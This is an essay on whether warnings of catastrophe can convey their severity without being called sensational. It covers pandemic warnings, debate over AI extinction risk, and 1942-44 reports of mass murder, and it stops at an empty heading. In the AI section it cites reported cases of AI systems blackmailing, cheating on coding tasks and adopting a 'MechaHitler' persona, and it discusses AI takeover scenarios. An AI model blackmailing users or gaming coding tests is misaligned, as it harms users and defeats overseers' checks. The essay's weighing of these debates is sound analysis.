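# Can a warning of catastrophe convey its severity without being called sensational?

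## What the argument claims

Michael Leavitt, the US Secretary of Health and Human Services under President George W. Bush, has said on several occasions that anything said before a pandemic sounds alarmist and anything done after it starts is inadequate. His remark resembles a more general argument about advance warnings, which are public statements that a specified harm may or will happen. According to this argument, nobody can convey in words how bad a foreseeable catastrophe would be without being accused of sensationalism, meaning exaggeration or wording that aims to excite rather than inform.

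Leavitt's wording changed over the years in ways that affect what he was claiming. The earliest traceable version of the whole remark comes from a speech to community leaders in Washington on 13 June 2007, which his department published as *Remarks as Delivered at the Pandemic Influenza Leadership Forum* (2007). The H5N1 bird flu virus had by then infected over 300 people and killed almost 200 of them. "Everything we do before a pandemic will seem alarmist", he told the audience, and everything we do after one "will seem inadequate". Both halves are about action, and his department had already held 50 flu summits around the country, stockpiled antiviral medicine for 40 million people and run advertisements on television and radio. Part of the second half dates from February 2006, when he was making a point about logistics rather than about how things seem. He told business leaders, in the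 paraphrase of MPR News' *Warning to businesses* (2006), to prepare at once because preparations made after a pandemic hits will be inadequate.

The claim about speech came later. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Leavitt said that "anything that you say in advance of a pandemic sounds alarmist", in Cheddar's *Former HHS Secretary Says Azar Following Well Established Plan on Pandemics*. In *Written Testimony* for a Senate hearing on 23 June 2020, Leavitt (2020) distinguished speech from action, writing that preparing in advance seems like an overreaction, talking in advance sounds alarmist, and whatever preparation took place seems too little once the pandemic starts.

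Leavitt did not call the problem insoluble in any of these versions. In 2007 he immediately added that the dilemma should not stop anyone from preparing, and he asked his audience for "words that inform, but not inflame", so he presumably thought such words existed. His remark describes how warnings sound, and the claim that the problem is impossible to solve needs another source.

### The argument in premises

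The full argument seems to have no single author. Its nearest relative in print is a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, that there is "no fire alarm" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Katja Grace (2021) took him to mean that no future development in AI will make it common knowledge that alarm about AGI is acceptable instead of embarrassing. This is a claim about events and what people infer from them. Somebody could accept it and still believe that a well-worded warning gets through. The argument about wording therefore has to stand on its merits, and it goes roughly like this:

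1. Some catastrophes are foreseeable: before the event, somebody has good evidence that the harm may or will happen, and of roughly how bad it would be.
2. The outcome lies far outside the ordinary experience of the people who need the warning.
3. A warning conveys the severity of such an outcome, in the sense of leaving hearers with a roughly correct idea of how bad it would be, only if it gives them an extreme picture.
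4. Before the event, hearers cannot compare the picture with the thing itself, so they compare it with ordinary experience, and it looks out of proportion.
5. Hearers call a statement sensational when it looks out of proportion.
6. Therefore any advance warning that conveys the severity of a foreseeable catastrophe will draw the charge of sensationalism, and a warning that escapes the charge has failed to convey the severity.

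Peter Sandman (2007), an American specialist in risk communication, gives Premise 3 some support. He compared officials who want the public to prepare calmly for a flu pandemic with students who want to break up with a boyfriend without hurting him. His wife, a university psychiatrist, used to tell such students that this was not possible, and Sandman thought a warning that worked would likewise have to cause fear. He wanted that fear to be proportionate and thought terror was more than was useful. He was also discussing how to get people to act, and psychologists call a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat a fear appeal. It is less clear whether people must be frightened just to understand how bad something would be, since they might grasp a death toll calmly.

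Premises 4 and 5 are generalisations about how people judge what they hear. The conclusion follows if both hold without exception, but few generalisations about audiences do, so the argument's success depends largely on how many exceptions there can be before the conclusion no longer follows.

### Three strengths of the claim

The conclusion does not specify who will object. On the weakest reading, someone always will, which is almost certainly true. Sandman (2009), writing on 29 April as swine flu spread, observed that every new risk brings out commentators ready to accuse officials of "fear-mongering". Others were already accusing US officials of warning too much while he was criticising the same officials for warning too little. No realistic evidence could refute the weak reading, because in a country of several hundred million people someone objects to nearly everything. Not much follows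 from it either, because a hostile column does not show that a warning failed with the people it was for.

A more interesting version, the majority claim, is that most of the intended audience (the people the speaker is trying to reach, such as legislators or householders in a flood plain) will object. Researchers can test this with surveys and experiments that show severe warnings to a sample of that audience and ask how bad the outcome would be and whether the message exaggerates. The majority claim is false for that audience if most people come away with about the right idea of the severity, only a minority call the message exaggerated, and the result recurs with other warnings. The test needs both questions because a bland message could easily avoid the charge of exaggeration by conveying nothing.

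The impossibility claim goes further, holding that no wording could convey a catastrophe's severity without most of the intended audience calling the warning sensational. It has to specify most of the audience, or it would be no different from the weak claim. A single well-documented warning that conveyed the severity and that most of its audience did not call sensational would refute it. No number of failed warnings could confirm it, because there is always some wording that nobody has tried.

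So evidence can refute the majority claim and, more easily, the impossibility claim. Leavitt's "anything that you say" is worded as the impossibility claim, though he probably meant something closer to the majority claim. People can easily shift between claims when they argue. For example, someone says that no wording could work, is shown a counterexample, and responds by citing a columnist who complained anyway.

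### Four distinctions

Severity is how bad an outcome would be if it happened, regardless of how likely it is. A 1 percent chance of a million deaths has the same expected toll as a certainty of 10,000 deaths, but the outcome would be a hundred times as severe. A speaker can be definite about the severity and openly doubtful about the probability. Sandman, in a shorter version of his swine flu column for *Nature*, recommended warnings that are "both scary and tentative", in which officials say in one sound bite that things could get very bad and that they could fizzle out.

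Hearers sometimes confuse the two. On 28 April 2009 The Washington Times (2009) accused the World Health Organization (WHO) of feeding hysteria with the statement that the swine flu virus "has the potential to become a pandemic". It complained that "flu" and "pandemic" are such powerful scare words that almost nobody notices the "may" and "could" around them. WHO declared a pandemic that June, and it turned out mild. The hedged statement was accurate, but anyone who took "pandemic" to mean "catastrophe" still got the wrong idea from it.

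Sandman criticised the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for the same gap between stating something and conveying it. Richard Besser, its acting director, said repeatedly in April 2009 that he was "very concerned", and Sandman agreed that Besser was not understating the risk. But Sandman thought the agency's biggest failure was doing too little to help people visualise a bad pandemic. In the longer version of the column, he described one himself: more corpses than coffins, virtually everything closed, and virtually nothing on the shelves of the shops that stayed open. Besser's words were true, but on Sandman's account they left the public without a correct idea of what the officials feared.

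A speaker can also separate content from tone. Sandman's "gold standard" was to say alarming things in a calm tone, and he credited Besser with doing so. For several days before the first US death from swine flu, Besser predicted in a soothing bedside manner that there would be deaths. The charge of sensationalism is partly about tone, and a speaker can adopt a calmer tone without leaving out any facts, which softening the content would require. But hearers also judge severity by tone. Sandman did not fault Besser for sounding reassuring, yet he reported that Besser left people feeling he didn't really want them to worry much. Sandman contrasted him with Harold Denton, the nuclear regulator at the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, whose rumpled, exhausted look left people feeling both that the risk was serious and that they were in good hands. If a calm delivery generally makes a risk seem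 less severe to hearers, a speaker has less room to separate content from tone than Sandman's advice suggests.

Finally, critics can accuse a speaker unfairly. Sandman expected critics of the 2009 warnings to feel vindicated if the virus receded, as if buying fire insurance were foolish because the house did not burn down this year. But critics are sometimes partly right, as in the case of WHO during the same pandemic. In 2010 mainstream commentators took up the allegation that WHO had invented a "fake pandemic" to enrich drug companies. Sandman (2014), in an index of his writing on infectious disease, called the allegation absurd but also faulted WHO for not acknowledging how mild the pandemic had stayed. Elsewhere Sandman judged WHO's warnings about the future to be right on target, but did not extend that praise to its status reports about the present.

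Sceptics can also point to the many technological apocalypses that people have predicted. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) argues that the number of widely expected ones suggests a common pattern behind them, but grants that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should evaluate separately. The argument about wording predicts only that critics will call warnings of catastrophe sensational. If it is correct, they will say this of accurate and inflated warnings alike, so a speaker cannot treat the charge as a sign of being right.

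### Why the catastrophe has to be foreseeable

People often illustrate the argument with events whose outcome everyone now knows, such as the pandemic of 2020 or the wartime killings that many people refused to believe in. Choosing cases that way leaves out warnings that met the same disbelief but that few people remember because the harm never came. A catastrophe counts as foreseeable only if there was good evidence for it at the time, judged without knowledge of the outcome, which is hard to do. On 29 April 2009, Sandman reported, flu experts were saying that the outbreak looked the way either a disastrous pandemic or a false alarm could look at that stage. A false alarm is a warning not followed by the harm, whether because the warning was wrong or because the less likely outcome did not occur. People who stocked up on tinned food that week had the same evidence as people who did nothing,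 and the mild outcome does not settle who was being reasonable.

What exactly the speaker foresaw also matters. Leavitt said in 2007 that he could not be certain H5N1 would spark a pandemic, but that he was sure pandemics would happen. The H1N1 swine flu virus caused a mild one in 2009, and a coronavirus caused a far worse one in 2020. H5N1 had not caused one when Sandman updated his index in April 2024. "Prepare for a pandemic" was therefore a sound warning, but many people in 2005 and 2006 heard a warning of an imminent bird flu pandemic, which was a false alarm. Sandman thought officials had seemed to imply that the virus would start a pandemic "by next Tuesday". Officials lost credibility with many citizens, and Sandman lost credibility with many officials for having pushed them. He thought this made it harder for anyone to sound the alarm in 2009. This is an example of the cry-wolf effect,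 in which people respond less to warnings after earlier false alarms.

In hindsight, people can also unfairly judge a successful warning as exaggerated, because successful prevention removes the evidence that prevention was needed. This is called the preparedness paradox. Whether or not a warning worked, people assign blame based on the outcome. After a severe outbreak, Sandman wrote, the public asks why officials did not warn more, and after a mild one it asks why they hyped the risk.

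### Extinction risk from AI

People also apply the argument to extinction risk from AI, the possibility that advanced AI systems cause the death of all or nearly all humans. The usual fear is that developers will build systems more capable than people and then lose control of them. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported it. The sentence gives no probability and does not describe the outcome, but Lewis (2023), in *The problem with AI apocalypticism*, still called it "apocalyptic". Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) grouped people who issue such warnings under "The Doomsayers". A more common label, usually hostile, is "doomer", for someone who thinks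 catastrophe from AI is likely. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes part of what it calls hysteria over AI to competition for attention, which rewards scary stories. Extinction is about as severe as a harm can be, and speakers have no precedent to point to. A post from the summer of 2026, *Warning shots a theory*, adds that a single AI incident could kill everyone with no guarantee of a smaller one first, in which case any warning would have to describe the harm before anything like it had happened. Some people advise speakers with such fears to talk about job losses or chatbot-assisted bioterrorism instead. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares reject that advice in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, arguing that it is dishonest and that audiences are good at noticing dishonesty.

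## Whether the reasoning holds

Most of the premises are plausible individually. But the conclusion holds only if the same people both grasp how bad the outcome would be and call the description of it exaggerated, and people who do one usually have little reason to do the other.

### The premises in order

Hardly anyone would deny Premise 1, that some catastrophes are foreseeable, for floods or pandemics, but the economist Tyler Cowen denies it for AI. He argued on his blog that nobody at the beginning of printing or fossil fuels had any real idea of the changes to come, and that nobody can foresee the effects of AI either. He wrote that people who argue themselves into worrying about extinction are under "an illusion of predictability". The blogger Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that complete uncertainty does not imply that things will be fine. If astronomers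 saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, nobody should conclude that it was harmless just because they couldn't predict what it would do.

Alexander also considered whether Cowen could rely on a base rate, or how often similar things have happened before. None of the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture has killed humanity, which suggests a rate near zero. But Alexander could also count about a dozen times when a more intelligent species succeeded an earlier one in the human line. He says the newcomers wiped out their predecessors every time, which suggests a rate near 100 percent. That count is doubtful, since one species can evolve into another without any killing, but choosing either comparison still requires an argument. Premise 1 requires only good evidence that the harm may happen, and such evidence can exist despite uncertainty, though uncertainty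 alone doesn't provide it.

Premise 2, that the outcome lies far outside the audience's ordinary experience, is true of human extinction but less true of a flood in a town that floods every generation. A recent near miss can also narrow the gap, because it gives the audience something better than everyday life to compare a warning with. In *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur*, the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy (2020) writes that the world came very close to nuclear war several dozen times, and suggests that these scares may have protected people from complacency. His daughter once flew from Rio de Janeiro to Paris the day before the same flight disappeared at sea, and he doubts that he would have felt the same fear if she had flown a month earlier.

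Premise 3 is true of a warning's content, even when the speaker delivers it calmly, as Sandman advised. If an engineer uses a table to show how many people would drown, people can still call the number exaggerated, and that is enough for the argument.

Premise 4 holds for people who have only ordinary experience to go on. But a hydrologist would compare a warning about a dam with the stress calculations, and a householder might trust the hydrologist. Dupuy, in *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, argues that people can know something with certainty and still be unable to believe it, in which case expertise and trust would help less than they should. His example is global warming. Scientists had publicised its existence and consequences for more than a quarter of a century while "crying out in the wilderness". But inaction on global warming is weak evidence for his claim,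 because people who fully believe in a problem may still not want to pay for the solution.

Premise 5 is the least secure, because all the earlier premises can be true of someone who never accuses the speaker of sensationalism. A person who finds a warning out of proportion can instead laugh at it, ask for the evidence, decide that the speaker has made an honest mistake, or soon forget it.

### Who accepts the warning and who objects

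To exaggerate is to make something out to be worse than it is. If a warning says that a dam failure would drown half the town, people who believe this will not normally think the warning exaggerates, but people who expect a few flooded cellars will. A warning can therefore convey the severity to some people and be called sensational by others, even if few people have both reactions.

The majority claim can be true only if some people both accept the warning's severity and call it sensational, because any two majorities of the same audience overlap. If 60 of 100 legislators leave a briefing with about the right idea of how bad the outcome would be, and 60 of the 100 call the briefing sensational, then at least 20 must have done both, since 60 and 60 add up to 20 more than the number of legislators.

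Some hearers agree that an outcome would be as bad as the speaker says but still find the warning sensational because they think the outcome is very unlikely. Others accept everything the speaker said and dislike the delivery. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticize AI warnings mostly on likelihood in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which they wrote for the website of their AI company, Mechanize. They attack the evidence that AI will kill everyone, but don't suggest that this would be any less bad than the warners say. Hearers who accept the severity and still call the warning sensational may be unusually common when the warning is about extinction, because the claim that everyone would die is easy to understand and most of the dispute is about whether it will happen.

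The claim that a warning can't convey a catastrophe's severity without being called sensational fails for an audience that already accepts both the severity and the risk. Flood engineers can discuss the flooding of a town among themselves without being accused of hype, and so can people at a meeting who all expect AI to cause extinction. If everyone in the audience rejects the severity, the speaker is called sensational without having conveyed it, so this case is no evidence about warnings that do convey it. The argument is strongest for a mixed audience, where the same speech has to address people who already believe the warning, people who never will and people who are still deciding.

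Günther Anders, a twentieth-century German philosopher, described a mixed audience in his retelling of the story of Noah, which Dupuy quotes at length. Tired of announcing a flood that nobody took seriously, Noah dresses in mourning and goes into the city. A crowd asks him who has died. He tells them that they have, and that it happened "tomorrow", which amuses them greatly. His wording brings a carpenter to his workshop that evening, offering to help build an ark "so that it may become false". Later a roofer joins them, partly because it is raining over the mountains. The parable proves nothing about real crowds, but it illustrates how a speech that most hearers laughed at could still reach the few people the speaker needed.

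A politician or scientist speaking in public is often in a harder position than Noah, because undecided listeners hear the laughter as well as the warning. If the speaker softens the warning for the sceptics, the undecided get a weaker idea of the severity. That loss may be large, but a trade-off between audiences does not make it impossible to convey the severity without being called sensational.

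### When a warning is worth giving

Whether people will call a warning sensational is a separate question from whether someone should give it. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 100, and people will take it only if someone warns them. If the probability of the loss is *p*, the precaution saves 100*p* on average, so it is worth taking when *p* is above 1 percent.

Now suppose the probability is 2 percent and the same situation arises 50 times. The precautions cost 50 in total and on average prevent one loss of 100, so everyone is better off for having listened. In the other 49 cases, nothing would have happened anyway. The precaution was right in all 50 cases on the evidence available, but 49 of the warnings look like mistakes to anyone who judges by results.

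The threshold is the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it prevents, so it changes when either does. If the precaution works only half the time, the threshold doubles to 2 percent. If the precaution always works but each false alarm also costs 1 unit in lost trust, the threshold is just under 2 percent. Whether the loss of trust is that large is an empirical question about the cry-wolf effect. People who expect great benefits from AI will put the cost of halting it much higher than 1. Cowen compared AI to fire, and thought it was good on balance that people went ahead with fire. If the precaution costs 20, a loss of 100 justifies it only when the probability is above 20 percent. Two people can therefore agree about the danger but disagree about whether a warning was justified.

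The rule is easy to abuse. If the loss is a million units, a one-in-a-million chance is enough to justify a precaution that costs one unit, so anyone who can imagine a big enough disaster can demand a precaution. Nobody can estimate chances that small with any confidence. The same reasoning would justify both halting AI in case it kills everyone and speeding it up in case it cures a plague that would otherwise kill everyone. So the rule is useful only when people have reasons for the probability they assign.

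A long run of false alarms counts against a speaker, but slowly. Suppose a hearer thinks a speaker is equally likely to be a careful forecaster, each of whose warnings has a 2 percent chance of coming true, or a crank whose warnings never come true. Nobody takes precautions, and 50 warnings pass without harm. The hearer should still think there is about a 27 percent chance that the speaker is the careful forecaster.

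### How much the charge counts as evidence

A hearer might reason that critics would not call a warning sensational unless something were wrong with it. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 warnings are accurate, meaning that the danger is about as great as the speaker says, whether or not the harm follows. If critics call 90 percent of the accurate warnings and 95 percent of the inaccurate ones sensational, they make the charge against 90 accurate warnings and 9,405 inaccurate ones. Just under 0.95 percent of the warnings called sensational are then accurate, compared with 1 percent of all the warnings.

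So a hearer who gave a warning a 1 percent chance of being accurate should lower that to about 0.95 percent if critics have called it sensational. Critics who object to nearly everything tell a hearer very little by objecting. In the same example, 10 accurate and 495 inaccurate warnings are not called sensational, so a hearer should raise the chance to about 2 percent if nobody has complained.

These figures are invented, and the result depends on them. If critics called only 20 percent of accurate warnings sensational, the charge would cut the 1 percent to about 0.2 percent, and a hearer would be right to take the charge seriously. A speaker who dismisses it is therefore assuming that critics can hardly tell accurate warnings from inaccurate ones, which may be true of only some critics.

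Being called sensational also doesn't show that a warning is accurate. Even if critics made the charge against 95 percent of accurate warnings and 90 percent of inaccurate ones, a hearer who had given the warning a 1 percent chance of being accurate should raise that only to about 1.05 percent.

Evidence about the danger itself can do much more. Suppose an inspector finds a crack in the dam, and such a crack is ten times more likely if the warning is accurate than if it is not. The odds that the warning is accurate rise from 1:99 to 10:99, so the hearer's 1 percent becomes about 9 percent. A second finding of the same strength, if it is independent of the crack, would bring the odds to roughly even. A speaker who has such evidence would usually do better to present it than to argue about whether the warning was sensational.

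### Objections from sceptics

The same arithmetic supports the sceptics' rule that extraordinary claims need strong evidence. Someone who gives a claim a 1 percent chance needs evidence about a hundred times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false before thinking it as likely as not. In *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*, daveshap, a YouTuber who campaigned for AI safety and then left the movement, applies the rule to the claim that AI will probably kill everyone. He reports that he could easily give AI systems whatever values he wanted, and he dismisses as artificial the experiments in which they behave badly. He also notes that two years after campaigners called for a pause in AI development in March 2023, there had been no pause and nothing bad had followed.

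Two years without a disaster are good evidence against forecasts of disaster within two years, but hardly any evidence against the forecast daveshap was answering, which by his own summary was that AI would take over by 2027. He is right, though, that "probably" is a strong word and that people who use it should give a great deal of evidence.

A speaker who claims only a few percent chance of catastrophe needs less proof than one who claims a high chance. Alexander recalls doctors saying early in the COVID-19 pandemic that there was no evidence the virus could spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question. By his account, they treated the lack of proof as a reason to oppose quarantine. Demanding proof makes more sense when deciding what to believe than when deciding whether to take a minor precaution. Sceptics can fairly answer that stopping AI development would not be a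 minor precaution.

Another objection is that sincere warners and attention seekers use the same words, so hearers cannot tell them apart by what they say. daveshap became better known by saying that AI might kill everyone. He found this intoxicating, and he thinks other warners mistake a growing audience for a sign that they are right, though they probably believe what they say. Incentives do not settle much either, because critics have them too. Barnett and his co-authors, for example, begin their essay by remarking that, according to their own critics, their work will destroy the world. Hearers would learn more by looking for things that attention seekers tend to avoid, such as dated forecasts, bets, or premises stated clearly enough for others to attack.

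Any doomsayer can also use the argument about wording to deflect criticism. A preacher who has calculated the date of the Second Coming can say, as an epidemiologist can, that people will call him sensational however he phrases his warning. That reasonably answers someone who objects only that the warning sounds overblown, but not someone who says that one of the speaker's premises is false or that the evidence is missing, as sceptics about AI often do.

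### Whether the forecasts can be tested

The essay by Barnett and colleagues replies to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. They summarise the book's central thesis as the claim that AI systems trained by anything like today's methods will have preferences very different from human ones and, once more powerful than people, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing what they want. Barnett and his co-authors complain that the book supports this with parables and an analogy to evolution. They ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about the weaker systems that come first, and say that without such predictions the theory is "functionally unfalsifiable". They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask to see a hostile superintelligence.

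Their main example is chatbots that behave well. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is weak evidence about what a chatbot wants, because its developers trained it to behave that way. Barnett and his co-authors answer that one could doubt anyone's good behavior in the same way. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be generous or planning to poison everybody, but the poisoning theory is implausible without specific evidence of a plot. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easy it would be to make them friendly, yet have declared each new finding compatible with their theory. They conclude that this reasoning is closer to theology than to science.

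The cookie example is weaker than it looks, because people have long experience of colleagues with cookies and have rarely met a poisoner among them, whereas nobody has any experience of AI more powerful than humanity. But the complaint about new findings is harder to answer. In their online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of AI behaving badly, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler", which they take as signs of alien drives. Barnett and his co-authors reply that people blackmail and cheat too, and that Hitler was a person. If bad behaviour supports the theory and good behaviour does not count against it, a reader may reasonably ask what evidence would count against it.

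In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. replies to that essay point by point. One reply is that human drives do not easily explain why a chatbot developed a persona obsessed with spirals. Another is that no existing AI could survive without people or take over from them, so none would gain anything by trying. If so, the theory never implied that today's systems would be plotting against anyone, and millions of harmless conversations with them do not refute it. But those conversations cannot test the theory either, which was the original complaint.

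A commenter under a repost of the essay by Barnett and colleagues objected to the demand for experiments. The commenter argued that some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable systems, and that when researchers do produce it in weaker ones, people dismiss the set-up as a toy. On this view, critics should answer a chain of reasoning about future systems on its merits, not just point out that it lacks experimental support.

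Some people who share Yudkowsky's worries argue that a forecast is falsifiable only relative to a rival forecast. Suppose one person expects AI to become very capable within a few decades and then kill everyone, while a critic expects it to stay weak. Rapid progress would count against the critic. But if the critic expects the same progress and a happy ending, no one could tell the two forecasts apart before the end, and the critic's forecast would be as untestable as the warning. Anyone who rejects the warning as false because it is unfalsifiable would then have to reject the critic's forecast too.

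This is mostly right, though the symmetry is not perfect. An eruption would refute the claim that a volcano will never erupt, but no number of quiet years could refute the claim that it will erupt one day. Quiet years do gradually make an eruption look less likely, so the difference is one of degree. Critics also point out that an astronomer who predicts an asteroid strike can normally say where in the sky the asteroid will be next month, and they ask why a theory of AI catastrophe cannot yield similar near-term predictions. Defenders answer that anyone can predict that a strong chess program will beat a novice without being able to predict its moves. But people trust that prediction because such programs have won a vast number of games. So the disagreement is about whether there are comparably good grounds for predicting how a contest with superintelligent AI would end, or for expecting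 a contest at all.

*Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks* accepts that the arguments for a high risk are unfalsifiable and have little experimental support, but adds that this does not make them wrong. That seems right, and it comes from someone who expects developers to solve the problem by trial and error. Being untestable is a reason to be less confident in the arguments, which is a much bigger problem for people who are nearly certain of doom than for people who put the chance at 5 percent. Going from 1 percent to 99 percent takes evidence or arguments almost ten thousand times more likely to turn up if the theory is true than if it is false, and support that strong usually comes from predictions that could have failed.

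### Warnings that defeat themselves

Some warnings are never tested because people act on them. The German philosopher Hans Jonas wrote in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (English edition, 1984) that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming", so it would be "the height of injustice" to mock the alarmists later because things had not turned out so badly. Being wrong "may have been their merit". *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith*, a review of the book in the Claremont Review of Books, takes this to mean that such predictions have a practical purpose, not a theoretical one. Taken alone, a practical purpose would also excuse a speaker who frightened people with an invented danger. Jonas's defence should apply only to someone who had good reasons for the warning at the time.

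In the example of the 50 warnings, only one would have been followed by a disaster if nobody had acted. If people took the precaution every time, that disaster did not happen either, and onlookers saw 50 warnings and no disasters. This is a simple case of the preparedness paradox. Dupuy adds that the doomsayer does badly either way. People show him no gratitude if the catastrophe comes, and may even accuse him of causing it. If it does not come, they ridicule him for posing as Cassandra, forgetting that she was right and nobody listened to her.

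The paradox also gives an excuse to people whose warnings were wrong, since they can claim that the warning worked. People can sometimes check this claim by asking whether anyone took the precautions and what happened where nobody did. They still ask these questions about the Y2K computer bug. The campaigners who called in 2023 for a pause in AI development cannot say that the pause prevented anything, because it never took place.

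Dupuy also sees a logical puzzle here. He contrasts a prophet with Bison futé, the French service that forecasts holiday traffic. Bison futé announces how bad the roads would be if drivers kept to their plans, so its forecast isn't false if they change their plans and the roads stay clear. A prophet claims to announce what will actually happen. To be right, a prophet must therefore announce a future that people's reactions to the announcement will bring about, or at least not prevent, which mathematicians would call a fixed point. A prophet of doom whose warning averts the doom has made the prophecy false, so in Dupuy's words the effective prophet of doom must be a false prophet.

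A warning stated as a probability can usually remain correct after people react to it. Suppose that announcing a 20 percent risk would frighten people into precautions that cut it to 2 percent, and that announcing 2 percent would leave it at 20. If their response changes gradually with the announced figure, some figure in between will still be correct after they react. Dupuy does not use this solution, because he thinks of the announced future as the only one there is and holds that probabilities do not apply to such a future. He proposes announcing a future in which people narrowly avoid the catastrophe, so that it stays vivid enough to deter them. *Making Catastrophe ‘Possible’*, a review of one of his books, describes him as wanting people to treat catastrophes as unavoidable and to predict them "so that they will not come true".

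Most warnings do not need anything so elaborate, because they are conditional, like traffic forecasts. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a conditional. If nobody builds it, the statement will not have been false, but nobody will have been able to check it.

The logical puzzle is serious only for people who say that doom is certain whatever anyone does. Dupuy criticises Yves Cochet, a French writer on the collapse of industrial society, for calling collapse certain by about 2030 and saying that people can now change its course only slightly. People who believe this have no reason to act. Dupuy quotes the philosopher Karl Jaspers, who thought that people who are certain war is coming help cause it, and that people who are certain of peace grow careless and also drift into war.

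## Reports of mass murder that were not believed, 1942 to 1944

In 1943 Jan Karski, a courier for the Polish underground, told a justice of the US Supreme Court how the Germans were killing the Jews of Poland, and the justice said he was unable to believe it. This is limited evidence that words cannot convey a catastrophe, because Karski was describing killings already under way rather than warning of future ones, and many other people who heard such news in those years believed it.

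### Karski in London and Washington

Karski had seen part of what he described. In 1942 the Jewish underground took him into the Warsaw ghetto twice. It also got him into a camp, disguised in a police uniform, where guards were forcing 120 to 130 people into each railway freight car. *The ‘Myth’ and Reality of Rescue from the Holocaust* (Frank Baron, 2000) quotes his account that lime on the floors burned these people's feet and gave off chlorine as they died. Karski thought the camp was Belzec, but in *Jan Karski audio interview* he accepts a biographer's finding that it was Izbica. He wrote that the most effective way to get his material across was "not to soften or interpret it", and he tried to reproduce even the gestures of the people who had sent him.

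Wojtek Rappak worked out in *„Raport Karskiego”* that the Polish government in exile issued a two-page report on 24 November 1942, the day before Karski landed in Britain. Historians later called it "Karski's report", but he did not write it. It contained figures that an outsider could assess. About 433,000 people had lived in the Warsaw ghetto in March, and the Germans had printed 120,000 ration cards for September and only 40,000 for October. The report also named Treblinka, Belzec and Sobibor as places of mass murder. The New York Times carried the story on page ten. On 17 December the Allied governments jointly condemned Germany's "bestial policy of cold-blooded extermination". In Rappak's view, this made the killing official knowledge, and any doubts after that could only be private.

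Karski saw Anthony Eden, the British foreign secretary, in February 1943. According to Baron, the discussion turned to relations between Poland and the Soviet Union, and Eden refused him a meeting with Churchill. Stanford News reported Karski as saying in 1995 that neither he nor Eden had raised the question of the Jews. If so, we cannot tell from Eden's response whether he would have believed the details of the killings.

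Accounts date the Washington meeting with the justice, Felix Frankfurter, to between May and July. Frankfurter, who was Jewish, said that he had heard conflicting reports and asked what was happening. Karski talked for about twenty minutes. According to the Polish historian Robert Kostro, Frankfurter then said that he was unable to believe him. The Polish ambassador protested that Frankfurter could not call Karski a liar to his face. Frankfurter answered, "I did not say this young man is lying", only that he was unable to believe him, and "there is a difference". Power Line's *Jan Karski's message* (2014), which adapts a book by the historian Walter Laqueur, gives Frankfurter's reply more bluntly as "I don't believe you".

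These versions seem to go back to Karski's own memory, and Rappak asks whether Frankfurter really disbelieved him. If Karski remembered correctly, Frankfurter seems to have accepted that Karski was honest but been unable to take in what he had seen. That is not an accusation of sensationalism, and it is close to Dupuy's claim that people can know something without believing it.

When Karski met President Roosevelt, he left out the details of the ghetto and the camp but passed on the Jewish underground's message that the Jews of Poland would soon cease to exist unless the Germans changed course or the Allies intervened. According to Power Line, Roosevelt replied, "Tell your nation we shall win the war". Karski thought he had failed, but John Pehle later claimed that the interview had changed the president's understanding of the problem. Pehle was the first head of the War Refugee Board, which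 Roosevelt set up in January 1944 to rescue victims of the Nazis.

### What people remembered from the First World War

In London Karski had also told his story to Lord Selborne, a British minister. Selborne replied that during the First World War rumours had spread all over Europe that German soldiers in Belgium were crushing babies' skulls against walls. According to Nagorski, he said the British had known the rumours were untrue but let them spread because they were good for morale. He told Karski that he was doing a great service and should try newspaper editors. Karski concluded that "they thought I was exaggerating out of hatred of the Germans". This is close to a charge of sensationalism, although Karski inferred it and Selborne apparently never said it outright.

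In *'Frightful Crimes'*, a thesis on the British press, Mosley (2002) summarises Laqueur's view that most newspapers thought the first reports of a planned extermination, in mid-1942, were "probably exaggerated". Laqueur suggested that their readers may have recalled that some of the British government's claims about German atrocities in Belgium during the First World War had turned out to be false. Mosley adds that later research by John Horne and Alan Kramer shows that other stories from Belgium were true. People who dismissed all such stories were therefore generalising too far from the false ones.

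This resembles the cry-wolf effect, except that British officials had spread the false stories or let them circulate, and Polish and Jewish witnesses lost credibility for it twenty-five years later. Some skepticism was reasonable in 1942, since anyone who knew only that a government at war was accusing its enemy of atrocities had good grounds to suspect exaggeration. Whether it stayed reasonable depends on whether the reports were independent. Suppose an official gave the claim of systematic extermination a 1 percent chance of being true, and each report was five times as likely to arrive if the claim was true as if it was false. Three independent reports would raise the chance to about 56 percent. An official who attributed all three to the same propaganda office would count them as one report, which would raise the chance to only about 5 percent.

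Historians disagree about how much the newspapers printed. Andrew Sharf found that between 1938 and 1942 nearly all papers mentioned the Nazi aim of ending Jewish life wherever Germany conquered. Tony Kushner thought that after December 1942 neither the press nor the government was eager to give the subject much attention, and quoted the MP Harold Nicolson's remark in late 1943 that "the Press was bored with atrocity stories". Mosley points out that Sharf worked from cuttings and that Kushner made no systematic survey of the papers. If Nicolson was right, at least some of the neglect had little to do with disbelief, since an editor could believe a story and still drop it as old news.

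### The Auschwitz report

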